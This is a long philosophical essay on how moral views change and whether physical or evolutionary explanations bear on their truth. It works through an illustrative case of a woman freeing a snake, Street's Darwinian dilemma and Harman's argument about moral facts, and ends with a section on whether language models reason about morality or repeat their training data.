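People disagree even about what problem a moral view should solve. Owen Flanagan, Hagop Sarkissian and David Wong think morality evolved and developed to harmonise the interests of people who live together, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2008 collection on the evolution of morality. If that is the problem, a woman whose new view only annoys her neighbours has not yet solved it. The reviewer remarks that people who think animals count morally might object to describing ethics as a matter of human well-being.

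Suppose instead that the problem is to value similar things similarly. A full account must then include a procedure, detailed enough to program, that takes a person from her old values to a new one, and a description of the brain tissue that runs the procedure.

### A snake in the strawberry net

Nora finds snakes repulsive. One evening she sees one tangled in the net over her strawberries, cutting itself as it twists. She would normally walk away, but she remembers her dog struggling in a wire fence. She asks herself why the dog's pain mattered and the snake's does not, and the only reason she can think of is that she likes dogs. She cuts the snake free. The next day she tells her neighbour that it is wrong to leave nets where snakes get caught.

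| Step | What happens in Nora | Likely tissue | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting valence | Pain feels bad to her, and snakes repel her | Dopamine neurons, amygdala and insula, among others | Well evidenced |
| A model of other minds | She represents the dog, and then the snake, as hurting | Regions that include the temporoparietal junction | Well evidenced for people, plausible for snakes |
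| Learned control of working memory | She keeps both animals in mind and doesn't walk away | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | Plausible |
| An abstract category | She classes both as things that can suffer | Perhaps the anterior temporal lobes | Guessed |
| A noticed inconsistency | She finds no difference that justifies her two reactions | Perhaps the anterior cingulate cortex | Plausible |
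| A changed disposition to act | She frees this snake, and later ones more readily | Prefrontal cortex and striatum | Plausible |
| An assertion to others | She says that leaving the net out is wrong | Language areas, for the sentence | Well evidenced for speech, guessed for why she says "wrong" |

Nora's fear of snakes is probably partly innate, but experience matters too. Around 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which other monkeys seemed to panic at toy snakes or at flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers.

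Nora has to weigh this aversion against her concern about pain, which is easier if the brain puts both on one scale. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports growing support for the idea that valence is the common scale for intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. He compares two theories of valence. One treats it as a command about an experience, such as "less of this!". The other, which he prefers, treats it as a representation of how good or bad something is for the creature in evolutionary terms. Unlike a command, a representation can be inaccurate, so if Nora's disgust represents a harmless snake as a threat, she has a reason to discount it.

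She must also see the snake as hurt. An article in The Psychologist argues that people judge an act as more immoral the more harmful it appears, and that arguments over abortion depend on whether people think a fetus can feel pain. A snake's pain is hard to see because it has no eyebrows and doesn't cry out. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that people born unable to feel pain recognised pain in faces about as well as others did, but tended to underrate injuries when they could not see or hear the victim react. Nora's own memories of pain may therefore help her most with an animal that shows so few signs of it.

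### Learning to hold a thought

Working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, is central to Campolo's account of human moral thinking in *Free agents* (December 2023). He calls it a mental sketchpad and thinks people learn to use it much as they learn to use their hands. A child discovers that some images are not out in the world, that nobody else can see them, and that she can hold them still or move them. When replaying a tune or having an idea feels good, she becomes more likely to use the sketchpad that way again.

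Campolo cites the psychologists Randall Engle and Michael Kane, who think control of working memory keeps a goal active and holds back habits that would interfere. Nora needs both, since her habit is to walk away. It is well established that adults have this control, but less certain that they learn it through reward. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank have, however, built a computer model of the basal ganglia in which reward signals train a network to select what to keep in memory and what to drop.

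On Campolo's account, symbols, language and culture then let people put abstract ideas on the sketchpad. They notice patterns in their own behaviour, such as "I did this because of that". They realise that they could pursue other goals, including ones unrelated to their evolved drives. So they ask which goals matter, and whether anything is worth doing at all. Campolo thinks moral thinking starts with these questions.

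Many people think conscious experience has value. Campolo attributes this agreement to shared instincts, such as empathy, and to habits of reasoning that everyone learns from the same world. He attributes much of the disagreement to differences in upbringing and culture. He also suggests two conditions that could have prevented moral thinking. If nothing had ever felt good or bad, people might never have formed the concepts of good and bad. A person who had always been alone on Earth might have formed them but never applied them to anyone else.

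Campolo offers no experiments that follow a person through this sequence, and his general question, whether anything is worth doing, is an unusual place to begin. Marius started from one wounded man and Lay from the slaves he had seen in Barbados. Nora can start from one snake without ever asking Campolo's question. But she does have to treat her own reaction as something she can examine and perhaps change, as Campolo describes.

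### A category that covers dogs and snakes

Campolo draws on the neuroscientist Peter Tse for the importance of abstraction. In *Symbolic thought and the evolution of human morality* (2008), Tse argued that morality is "rooted in both our capacities to symbolize and to generalize". He proposed cross-modular binding as the mechanism. Brains keep a temporary record of each object they perceive, called an object file, which holds its colour, shape and other features together. Tse thinks the barriers between these files broke down during human evolution, so that people could link any two representations, even deliberately and without repeated experience.

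Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives Tse's example of a man who sees a tree beside a bush and thinks of his wife and son, because the sizes in each pair are related in the same way. People can also decide that a tree stands for their spouse. Tse traces art, music, dance and abstract reasoning to the same change. In Nora's case, the link would be between an animal struggling in wire and an animal struggling in a net.

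Such links can support cruelty as well as concern. Tse and the philosopher Kathleen Wallace discuss both sadism and moral judgment as things that symbolic thought made possible. The reviewer finds Tse's hypothesis promising but doubts that much about right and wrong follows from it.

Binding alone may also not be enough to produce an abstract category. Hummel and Heaton (2026), in *From basic affordances to symbolic thought*, cite evidence that symbolic thought requires dynamic binding, in which neurons join into temporary groups as needed, but that binding alone does not produce it. In a seminar abstract on World Wide's *symbolic cognition* page, Hummel names two missing capacities, based on simulations with a program called LISA: combining several roles into a complete relation, and mapping one set of relations onto another. Without either, LISA could still generalise about what things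 are good for but could not reason symbolically.

Nora would use the first capacity to think "the wire is injuring the dog", with the wire and the dog each in the right role. She would use the second to match that thought to "my net is injuring the snake". The snake corresponds to the dog, and Nora, who hung the net, to whoever put up the wire. A simulation can show that a program needs these capacities, but brains may form the category in some other way.

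### How the snake's pain could outweigh the disgust

Once Nora has the category, ordinary learning could attach a value to it. The rule that taught the small boy not to hit his sister needs one change for this. Each scene now has several features, and the prediction V is the sum of their values:

V = w₁ + w₂ + …

w ← w + α(r − V), for every feature present

Here w is the value of one feature, and the value of every feature in the scene changes by the same fraction of the error. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule like this in 1972 to explain how animals learn which signals predict food or a shock.

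Suppose Nora's brain records two features of any painful scene, the kind of creature and the fact that it is suffering. Each scene is worth −9 to her, and α is one third.

| Scene | Prediction | Error | Value of "suffering" afterwards | Value of "person" | Value of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in pain | 0 | −9 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| A dog in pain | −3 | −6 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| After many more of both | −9 | 0 | −6 | −3 | −3 |

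"Suffering" gets the largest share because it was present every time. If she learns from n kinds of creature, its value settles at −9 × n/(n + 1), which is −4.5 for people alone, −6 for people and dogs, and −6.75 for people, dogs and cats.

Now she finds the snake. She has learned nothing about hurt snakes in particular, but she is 80 per cent confident that this one is suffering. Leaving it there is worth 0.8 × −6 = −4.8. Freeing it would end the suffering, but she would have to touch it, which her aversion values at −4. Freeing the snake is the less bad option, so she does it. Small changes in the numbers reverse the decision:

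| Change | Leaving the snake | Freeing it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.8 | −4 | Frees it |
| She is only 50 per cent confident that it suffers | −3 | −4 | Leaves it |
| She has learned only from people | −3.6 | −4 | Leaves it |
| Her aversion is −5 | −4.8 | −5 | Leaves it |
| She has no shared category | 0 | −4 | Leaves it |

With a weaker belief, a narrower experience or a stronger aversion, she would not act, but she would still give the snake's pain some weight and might walk away feeling bad about it. She would lack the new view altogether only if she lacked the category. Her brain would then store −9 for a hurt person, −9 for a hurt dog and nothing for a hurt snake. Even if she were certain that the snake was in agony, that would not affect her decision, so telling her more about snakes would not help.

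These numbers are invented, and they show only that ordinary learning could extend disvalue from dogs to snakes. They also leave open which category Nora forms. People and dogs both suffer, but they are also warm, have expressive faces and cry out. A brain that attached the −6 to crying out would assign no disvalue to a silent snake's suffering. The size principle, which explained how a child might infer a narrow rule from a few scoldings, makes this problem worse. Everything Nora has seen suffer so far was warm-blooded, so her experience favours "warm-blooded creatures in pain" over "creatures in pain". To reach the wider category, she has to ask whether warm blood makes a moral difference and decide that it doesn't.

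### The robot that valued yellow

Suppose Nora has decided that any animal's suffering matters. Something still has to turn that conclusion into physical action. Campolo uses a robot to illustrate how this could happen. The robot is made entirely of automatic mechanisms, each as simple as a switch that turns on a light.

The robot's programmers give it rules for acting, such as ducking when something flies at its head. For fun, they also give it rules for storing beliefs. Under one of these, if the robot sees yellow, it will store the belief that yellow is the most important colour and that it should choose the yellowest of otherwise identical options. At first this belief has no effect, because the action rules alone determine what the robot does.

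But the robot also has a monitor that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. The monitor misses many conflicts, but when it detects one, it saves an action that fits the belief better. The next time the situation arises, the monitor makes the robot take the saved action, then makes that action the default by overwriting the old rule. After many bad choices of clothes, the robot puts on yellow shoes instead of red ones on New Year's Eve.

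*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot without such a monitor. Its code makes it scan the room and fire a laser at anything that registers as blue. If someone teaches it exactly how a hologram projector works, it keeps firing as before, because its code never uses what it has learned. In Campolo's robot, by contrast, a stored belief can rewrite the rules for acting.

Campolo compares the monitor to human attention, and compares what follows to a mixture of suppressing a habit, feeling dissonance and forming a new habit. Nora could change in the same way, first by forcing herself to free one snake and later by freeing snakes with less effort. Rue makes a related argument in *Sociobiology and Moral Discourse* that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic systems that let them override their default morality.

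The robot shows that behaviour can come to follow a belief about value through automatic processes alone. It doesn't show where such a belief comes from, since, as Campolo says, the programmers supplied the robot's belief about yellow. He would replace their rule with reasoning that the agent has learned, which is the hard part.

The example also assumes that the monitor corrects actions to fit beliefs. A monitor could instead correct beliefs to fit actions. If a robot built that way chose red shoes all year, it would conclude that red was the most important colour. This is rationalisation, and it needs no more machinery than Campolo's version. People seem to do both. An account of Nora therefore has to explain why she gave up her indifference to the snake instead of deciding that her dog's pain had never mattered much.

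Part of what is missing, according to a reader's comment on *Free agents*, is some idea of what would count as evidence when an agent reasons about what is good. Human philosophers tend to use their intuitions about particular cases, though they consider these intuitions unreliable. Nora treats her sympathy for the dog as evidence and her disgust at the snake as a distraction. She may be right, but the robot has nothing that could make this distinction.

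Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, raises a different objection. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away. Likewise, a robot's programming and surroundings explain what it does without being reasons for which it acts. Campolo could reply that the belief about yellow is unlike oversleeping because it represents something in favour of the yellow shoes. The reply is fair if the robot's stored sentence is a belief, which the example assumes.

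### What would refute the account

According to the account, Nora changed her mind by holding two cases in working memory and comparing them. If this is right, fewer people should change their minds when they have to memorise a string of digits while comparing a snake with a dog. If just as many do, the comparison is probably not what changes people's minds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* contrasts autonomous moral reflection with the view that emotion causes the judgment and reasoning rationalises it afterwards. On the second view, Nora felt sorry for the snake as soon as she saw it bleeding and thought of the dog later. Researchers could test this by showing one group a film of the snake alone and another group the same film plus one of a dog in the same trouble. If both groups became equally concerned about snakes, the account in which the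 comparison with the dog changed Nora's view would be wrong about people like her.

A riskier prediction from the toy calculation is that people who have learned to care about several kinds of animal should extend their concern to a new kind more readily than people who have learned about only one. A survey could not test this well, because kind people may keep more pets. An experiment could randomly assign people to learn about injuries in either one unfamiliar species or three, with the same number of examples in each group, and then show both groups a new species.

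Another threat comes from evolutionary psychology. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* holds that evolved systems generate intuitions about how people ought to treat one another. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found evidence for a specialised ability to detect cheats. They gave people the rule that anyone who borrows a car must fill its tank. When told that the tank was not full, 76 per cent checked whether anyone had borrowed the car. On logically similar problems that do not involve cheating, typically fewer than a third make the corresponding check. The effect also appeared with rules that did not concern the people tested, such as one that only men with a tattooed face may eat cassava root. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this suggests that people are not merely more motivated to catch cheats, but would still like researchers to test motivation by rewarding correct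 answers.

A snake in a net has made no bargain, so if all moral thinking ran on mechanisms for particular ancestral problems, Nora's concern for the snake would have to be a misfire of one of them, perhaps the one that makes people care for helpless children. The account would then overstate the role of general reasoning.

### Why "wrong", and why should anyone else agree?

Even if every step passed these tests, the account would not explain why Nora thinks that leaving the snake would be wrong but that touching it would merely be horrible. The calculation gives −4.8 for leaving the snake and −4 for touching it, and both numbers measure only how strongly she avoids something.

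G. E. Moore thought that asking "Is this good?" involves a different state of mind from asking whether something is pleasant, desired or approved. Expressivists agree, but attribute the difference to the kind of attitude involved. A longer physical account could also describe the feelings and behaviour connected with Nora's thought. She would feel guilty if she left the snake, even if nobody knew, and she would object if her neighbour left one. She feels neither guilt nor indignation about people who avoid touching snakes. Philosophers would still disagree about whether having such effects is enough for a thought to be about wrongness.

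Nora's neighbour says that he doesn't care about snakes. He has never classed them with dogs, and his aversion to them is −7. Complete accounts of both their brains would not settle which of them ought to change. Nora could add the premise that equal suffering matters equally, but that is a moral premise, and he can reject it. The reviewer describes this as a general dilemma for anyone who argues from science to ethics. A moral premise is likely to be as controversial as the conclusion, but without one, the facts do not yield a moral conclusion.

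Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong answer that they aim only to show, by ordinary inductive reasoning, that some moral norms are reasonable, not to prove them. The reviewer replies that in practice they assume the moral views they need. Marr's levels do not solve this problem for Nora either. A scientist could use them to say that her brain is more consistent than her neighbour's in valuing similar things similarly, but the neighbour can still ask why he should want his brain to be more consistent in this way.

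## Does a physical explanation of a moral view count for or against its truth?

Nora's neighbour can accept every fact about snakes and brains and still deny that it is wrong to leave the net out. David Hume noticed the difficulty in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality went from saying what "is" true of God or human affairs to saying what people "ought" to do, without explaining the change. An essay in Boston Review gives the example of a dropped stone, which has no obligation to fall and does nothing wrong if it takes longer than expected.

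Hume's gap means that wholly non-moral premises do not logically imply a conclusion about what someone ought to do. For example, "The snake is in pain" does not imply "Nora ought to free it". The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that this rule has trivial exceptions. "Snakes feel pain" does imply "Either snakes feel pain or everyone ought to wear yellow shoes", but this gives nobody a reason to wear yellow shoes. Hume's point does not show that the moral premise needed to conclude that Nora ought to free the snake is false. It also does not rule out that facts can support a moral view without proving it.

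In 1903, G. E. Moore gave his open question argument against defining "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. It isn't pointless, even for people who think the answer is always yes. Moore thought the same was true of any natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Citrini (2022), in *Moorean Metaethics and Evolutionary Metaethics*, says Moore's book inadvertently led other philosophers to look for alternatives to moral realism.

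Moore's argument doesn't establish his conclusion, because two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. Similarly, the open question doesn't rule out discovering that goodness is some natural property, but we would still need to explain what such a discovery would look like.

### The burning cat

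Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his 1977 introduction to ethics, that moral facts fail a test that scientific facts pass. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton". His training partly explains this thought, but so does the proton that caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

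Suppose someone turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain her thought, we need to mention what the children did and her moral sensibility. Harman sees no need to add that the act really is wrong.

He considers whether the children might have burned the cat because it was wrong. In that case, he answers, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true. He also considers whether ethics might be like mathematics, since nobody can see the number 12 either. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, and nobody seems to need purely moral assumptions for that.

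Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. His test, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would have been the same had the assumption been false. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) explains that Sturgeon thinks the wrongness of burning the cat is relevant by this test. If what the children were doing had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty. They might have been petting the cat, and nobody would have condemned them.

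Another of Sturgeon's examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's conduct by saying he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also suggests that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps explain where widespread opposition to slavery arose. If so, how bad slavery was would partly explain why people came to condemn it.

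Harman could answer that Woodworth's vanity, indecision and indifference to the people he was meant to save leave nothing for his badness to explain. Sturgeon thinks his badness consisted in those traits, much as being water consists in being H₂O. He regards this as something people discover, and could be wrong about, rather than a definition.

Sturgeon's test is easier to pass than it looks, because people use their own moral views to imagine what would have been different. A judge in 1500 could say that if it had not been right to burn a certain woman, she would not have been a witch, so she would not have confessed and he would not have thought that burning her was right. Sturgeon concedes that a false moral theory leads to false moral observations, but fairly points out that false scientific theories also lead to false observations. His test therefore shows only that moral facts could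 explain moral beliefs if our moral views are roughly correct, and the judge would say the same about his own views.

### Street's dilemma

A debunking argument is an argument that the cause of a belief gives no reason to think the belief true. Suppose a man learns that he believes there are 312 apples in a barrel only because a hypnotist told him so. There may be 312 apples, but he should stop relying on the belief until he has counted them.

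Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies this kind of reasoning to values. Her opponents are realists, by which she means people who think that value is independent even of the attitudes everyone would have after reflection. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has none.
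3. If it has none, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong, unless there has been an astonishing coincidence.
4. If it has one, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is available.
5. Realism therefore leads either to sweeping scepticism or to bad science, so we should reject it.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people across cultures tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced our considered judgments indirectly. It shaped unreflective tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these tendencies shape our considered judgments. If we had evolved more like lions, men might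 often feel they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

To support the third premise, Street compares a realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but only by luck. A realist may object that people can steer by reflecting on their values. Street answers that people can test their values only against other values, which selection has also influenced.

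The better hypothesis in the fourth premise is that values link circumstances to useful responses. A hand jerks back from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. Similarly, judging that we should care for our children makes us care for them, and ancestors who cared for theirs left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. This account doesn't require independent moral truths. It can also explain why people tend to treat outsiders worse, which many of us now think is wrong, and why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

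Street says Darwin is not essential to the argument. Any scientific explanation of our values would raise the same problem if the causes it described had influenced enough of them and the explanation worked better without independent moral truths. A complete account of how people come to hold views like Nora's might meet both conditions. If so, it would count against the idea that leaving the net out is wrong regardless of what anyone values, though it would not show that leaving it out is harmless or permissible.

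### Doubts about the evolutionary story

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) questions the first premise. According to a popular theory, people condemn incest between siblings because they evolved an aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with. But the taboo is about siblings, whether or not they grew up together, and it applies to everyone, while an aversion affects only one's own behaviour. Similarly, Nora's disgust at snakes does not make her think other people ought to avoid them. An instinct to do something therefore does not explain a rule that everybody must do it.

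This objection does not help realists much, because the rule may have other causes that are no better at tracking moral truth. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends realism more directly by arguing that the main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail.

Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument proves too much. If it undermines reasons for action that are independent of our attitudes, it also undermines such reasons for belief, like the reason a vapour trail gives a physicist to believe in a proton. Street thinks her argument can be extended to reasons for belief. This is a serious drawback, because her case depends on there being good reasons to prefer one scientific explanation to another, and she would have to say that those reasons also depend in some way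 on our attitudes.

### Replies from realists

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, which makes it easier to see how people could know them. Richard Boyd, quoted in a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), thought that observations would play "the same role" in moral inquiry as in other empirical inquiry about people. Many naturalists begin with what morality does for people, such as keeping cooperation stable, and take moral facts to be facts about what does this well. Noticing which practices stopped a group from fighting would have benefited our ancestors, just as noticing leopards did.

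Street asks how naturalists know which natural facts are the moral ones, such as why they should choose facts about cooperation over facts about military glory. They have to rely on their existing values to decide, and natural selection shaped those values, so the same dilemma applies to that choice. She exempts naturalists who say that the answer depends on our attitudes. Peter Railton, for instance, thinks that a person's own good is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed, so her good would change if those informed wishes did. Railton considers himself a realist about morality, but Street classifies this account of a person's good as antirealist. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a view "realist" if it holds that values are natural and discoverable but depend on what people care about.

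In a 2010 paper, David Enoch accepts that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs, but he argues that the two match because both are linked to survival. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards valuing things that help them survive, and if survival is good, many of those things are good too. The beliefs and the truths would then agree, like two clocks that a clockmaker had set to the same time. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he borrows from Leibniz.

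The obvious objection is that Enoch's argument assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs under suspicion. Enoch can reply that people also have to use their senses to check whether their senses are reliable. But a lion that could reason about morality could use the same argument. It would assume that spreading its genes was good, notice that killing another male's cubs helped it to do so, and conclude that its values matched the moral truth. Since the argument supports the lion's values as well as it supports ours, it is not much evidence that ours are right. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism also avoids the need for tracking but faces another version of Street's dilemma.

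Michael Huemer argues that societies with different traditions have been converging on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised these values as objectively correct. Cofnas argues that the convergence happened because large numbers of people gain from liberal values, and because societies suppress violence better as they get richer and make it easier for people to empathise with others. Empathy, he adds, evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Both explanations predict the convergence, so convergence alone doesn't show which is right. Better evidence for Huemer's explanation would be a liberal view that spread among people who neither gained from it nor sympathised with those it protected. Benjamin Lay had nothing to gain from opposing slavery, but he had seen the beatings in Barbados and may have acted out of sympathy.

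Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer agree with Street about most moral beliefs but try to defend the belief that we have a reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially, which natural selection seems unlikely to have favoured. Guy Kahane replies that this principle is empty until someone says what is good for these beings, and that selection has shaped our ideas about that too. His objection also applies to Nora's premise that equal suffering matters equally, because evolution explains well why suffering seems to matter, even if it may not explain why we think it matters equally.

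### Bullies and meat

Cofnas also describes how human evolution could have tracked moral truth. He starts with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that, until about 250,000 years ago, a dominant male and his allies ruled each human group, as happens among chimpanzees. Then the other men banded together, overthrew the bullies permanently, and enforced rules against domination and in favour of sharing meat. Rule-breakers faced ridicule, expulsion or death, so people with a conscience had more descendants.

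Some of the evidence comes from modern nomadic foragers, who consistently enforce political equality among men. Other evidence comes from cut marks on the bones of animals that people butchered in the Middle East. The marks from 400,000 years ago are rather chaotic, as if several people had cut into the carcass from different sides. Those from 200,000 years ago look more like the work of one person dividing up the meat.

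Ordinary natural selection has no goal, but these rule-makers had a kind of society in mind. If they had worked out by reasoning that nobody should dominate anyone else, and had punished people who dominated others, they would unknowingly have bred a moral sense that matched the moral truth. Cofnas calls this "realist social selection".

He then argues it probably didn't happen. Primates evolved to dislike being dominated, and a man who is unlikely to become the dominant male is better off if there isn't one. Sharing meat insures every hunter against a bad week. Self-interest would therefore lead to the same rules as moral insight, and anyone who thinks insight produced them has to treat the match as a coincidence.

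A realist could deny that this is a coincidence. If morality consists largely in giving weight to everyone's interests, rules that many self-interested people can accept will tend to look like moral rules. But then we don't need moral insight to explain the rules, which was Harman's point about the cat. The foragers' rules also often gave outsiders much less protection and varied widely in how they treated women. Cofnas doesn't think this is a serious problem for realists, since early humans need not have got everything right, but it is what we would expect from a bargain among male hunters.

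### Street's alternative

Street says that nothing was valuable before there were living things to value it. On the constructivist view she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she does after testing all her values against one another and against the facts. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. If this view is right, it is no coincidence that breaking our bones is bad and that we evolved to think so, because evolution supplied the values from which the truth is constructed. People can still be wrong on this view, as a man is when he thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment but would give up that belief after testing it in this way.

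This makes consistency reasoning, such as Nora's comparison of the snake with her dog, a way to find out what is true. But if her neighbour thought everything through and still didn't care about snakes, he would have made no mistake. A judge in 1500 who had no false beliefs about witches, and whose values all supported the burnings, would also have made no mistake. Realists find that hard to accept. *Medusa's Gaze Reflected* (Graber 2012) also poses a Darwinian dilemma for antirealists.

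Pain seems to be the best case for realism, because it is hard to believe agony is bad only because someone has an attitude towards it. Street asks whether pain is a sensation that somebody could enjoy. If so, it no longer seems bad for a patient once a miracle drug makes him enjoy it. If not, because a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it is inclined to avoid it, then its badness depends on that inclination. This is a good argument, but the inclination belongs to the creature in pain. The snake's pain can therefore be bad for the snake whatever Nora's neighbour thinks about it, though he can still ask why that should matter to him.

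### What science could find, and why anyone should care

Epistemic naturalism is the view that we can know moral facts by observing the physical world, as we know scientific facts, but it does not imply realism. Linguists can discover that English adjectives usually come before their nouns, but this is true only because English speakers talk that way. Scientists might similarly discover which norms people evolved to accept, or which they would still accept after reflection, and find no moral facts beyond these. That would be consistent with Street's constructivism. Campolo has proposed testing naturalism with an AI, but even a machine that learned moral facts from observation might have learned only facts about what people accept or would accept.

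Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, asks whether natural moral facts, if they exist independently of our attitudes, could have the authority people expect of morality. Naturalists usually think a person's reasons for acting ultimately come from what she cares about. On this view, someone who doesn't care about morality may have no reason to be moral and need not be irrational in ignoring it. Critics object that morality applies to everyone, including extreme sadists and Hume's "sensible knave", who behaves well only when it benefits him.

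Isserow replies that "human beings have reason to be moral" is a generalisation, like "elephants care for their young". Some elephants do not, but the statement means more than that most do. Calves mature slowly and need milk for years, and mothers usually have one at a time, so caring for the young is a normal part of being an elephant. Human emotions and social life may likewise make it normal for people to have reasons to be moral.

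This explains why morality matters to most people, but it gives a sadist no reason to change except that he is unusual. It also does not apply to nonhuman beings. On this view, a machine might know every moral fact and have no reason to act on any of them, which is close to the orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals.

A second problem is that naturalists may have to accept that some terrible acts are right. If the moral code is whatever best keeps a society together, and burning witches turned out to do that, burning witches would be right. Isserow thinks naturalists can distinguish perverse codes from legitimate ones on principled grounds.

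### What the machine of 1500 would have done

If Harman is right that moral facts explain nothing, there are still several ways to understand moral claims. His extreme nihilism treats morality as an illusion, to be given up as an atheist gives up religion. This is a severe form of error theory, since some error theorists would keep moral language because it is useful. His moderate nihilism is close to expressivism, though it allows that some moral judgments are commands. On this view, expecting moral judgments to explain an observation is like expecting "Alas!" to explain one.

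A machine that condemned the witch hunts in 1500 could go through exactly the same physical process whichever of these theories was correct, though the correct theory would determine what the machine had achieved.

| Position | What a new moral claim is | What a machine would have to do to make one |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A discovery, if the claim is true | Reach a true claim by a route that makes its truth more than luck |
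| Constructivism | A construction, which is correct if it follows from the right kind of reasoning or agreement | Work out what that reasoning or agreement supports. On Street's version it would start from the values of whoever the claim is about, so a claim about its own reasons would require it to have values |
| Expressivism | A new attitude, such as disapproval of a practice that everyone had accepted | Have the attitude, or something that does the same work in guiding its behaviour and in what it urges on others. Printing the sentence would not be enough |
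| Error theory | A new error, though perhaps a useful one | Come to believe that something is right or wrong when nobody had believed it before. Its facts and its logic might be faultless apart from the assumption that anything is right or wrong |

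## Do language models reason about morality or repeat what they have read?

Today's chatbots condemn the witch hunts, but they learned from the writing of the past two centuries, in which almost everyone who discusses the hunts condemns them. A model could reach the right verdict in at least three ways. It might recall a passage that condemns the hunts. It might complete a pattern, because words such as "torture" and "innocent" usually come shortly before a condemnation. Or it might reason, by identifying the facts that count against the hunts and basing its verdict on them.

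These explanations make different predictions. A model that relies on memory should do worse on unpublished cases. A model that completes patterns should change its verdict when only the wording changes, and it may miss a changed fact if the wording stays nearly the same. A model that reasons should respond only to the facts that matter. Pattern completion and reasoning are not sharply distinct, since a sufficiently abstract pattern works like a rule, and people also learn to reason from examples. But we can still ask how far a model's good judgment extends beyond the kind of case it learned from.

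### Why right verdicts prove little

Most tests of moral competence can't show whether a model is reasoning or repeating what it has read. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethics, and 66 of them used a fixed set of cases. Once published, such a set can end up in the training data of later models, sometimes with the answers. This is called contamination, and it means a high score may reflect memory.

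A second problem is that whoever writes a test case has already picked out the details that matter, even if the case is new. Someone who writes "Anna lied to her dying mother about the will" has chosen to mention the lie, the illness and the will, and to leave out details such as the weather. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1 per cent. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

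In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, including Joshua May, published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in *Nature*. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). The difference matters in practice because a hospital that wanted a model to help allocate organs could check its answers to a thousand past cases, but not to next year's. UAB, May's university, quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

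*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the three obstacles from the roadmap. The first, the facsimile problem, is that it is hard to tell whether a good answer comes from moral reasoning or from imitating the training text. The second is that moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, which appear alongside morally irrelevant ones. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own.

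Each obstacle suggests a kind of test. Researchers can invent cases in which the familiar answer is wrong, change one consideration at a time, or check whether a model that adopts a perspective applies it consistently.

### Six models against the public

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, a study that first appeared in 2025, divide moral competence into five abilities. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a double dose by mistake, the patient is fine, and the nurse asks a colleague not to report it. A competent judge would:

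1. identify the morally relevant features, such as the double dose and the request for silence;
2. decide how important each one is;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. combine these reasons into an overall judgment;
5. notice what else she needs to know, such as whether the nurse has done this before.

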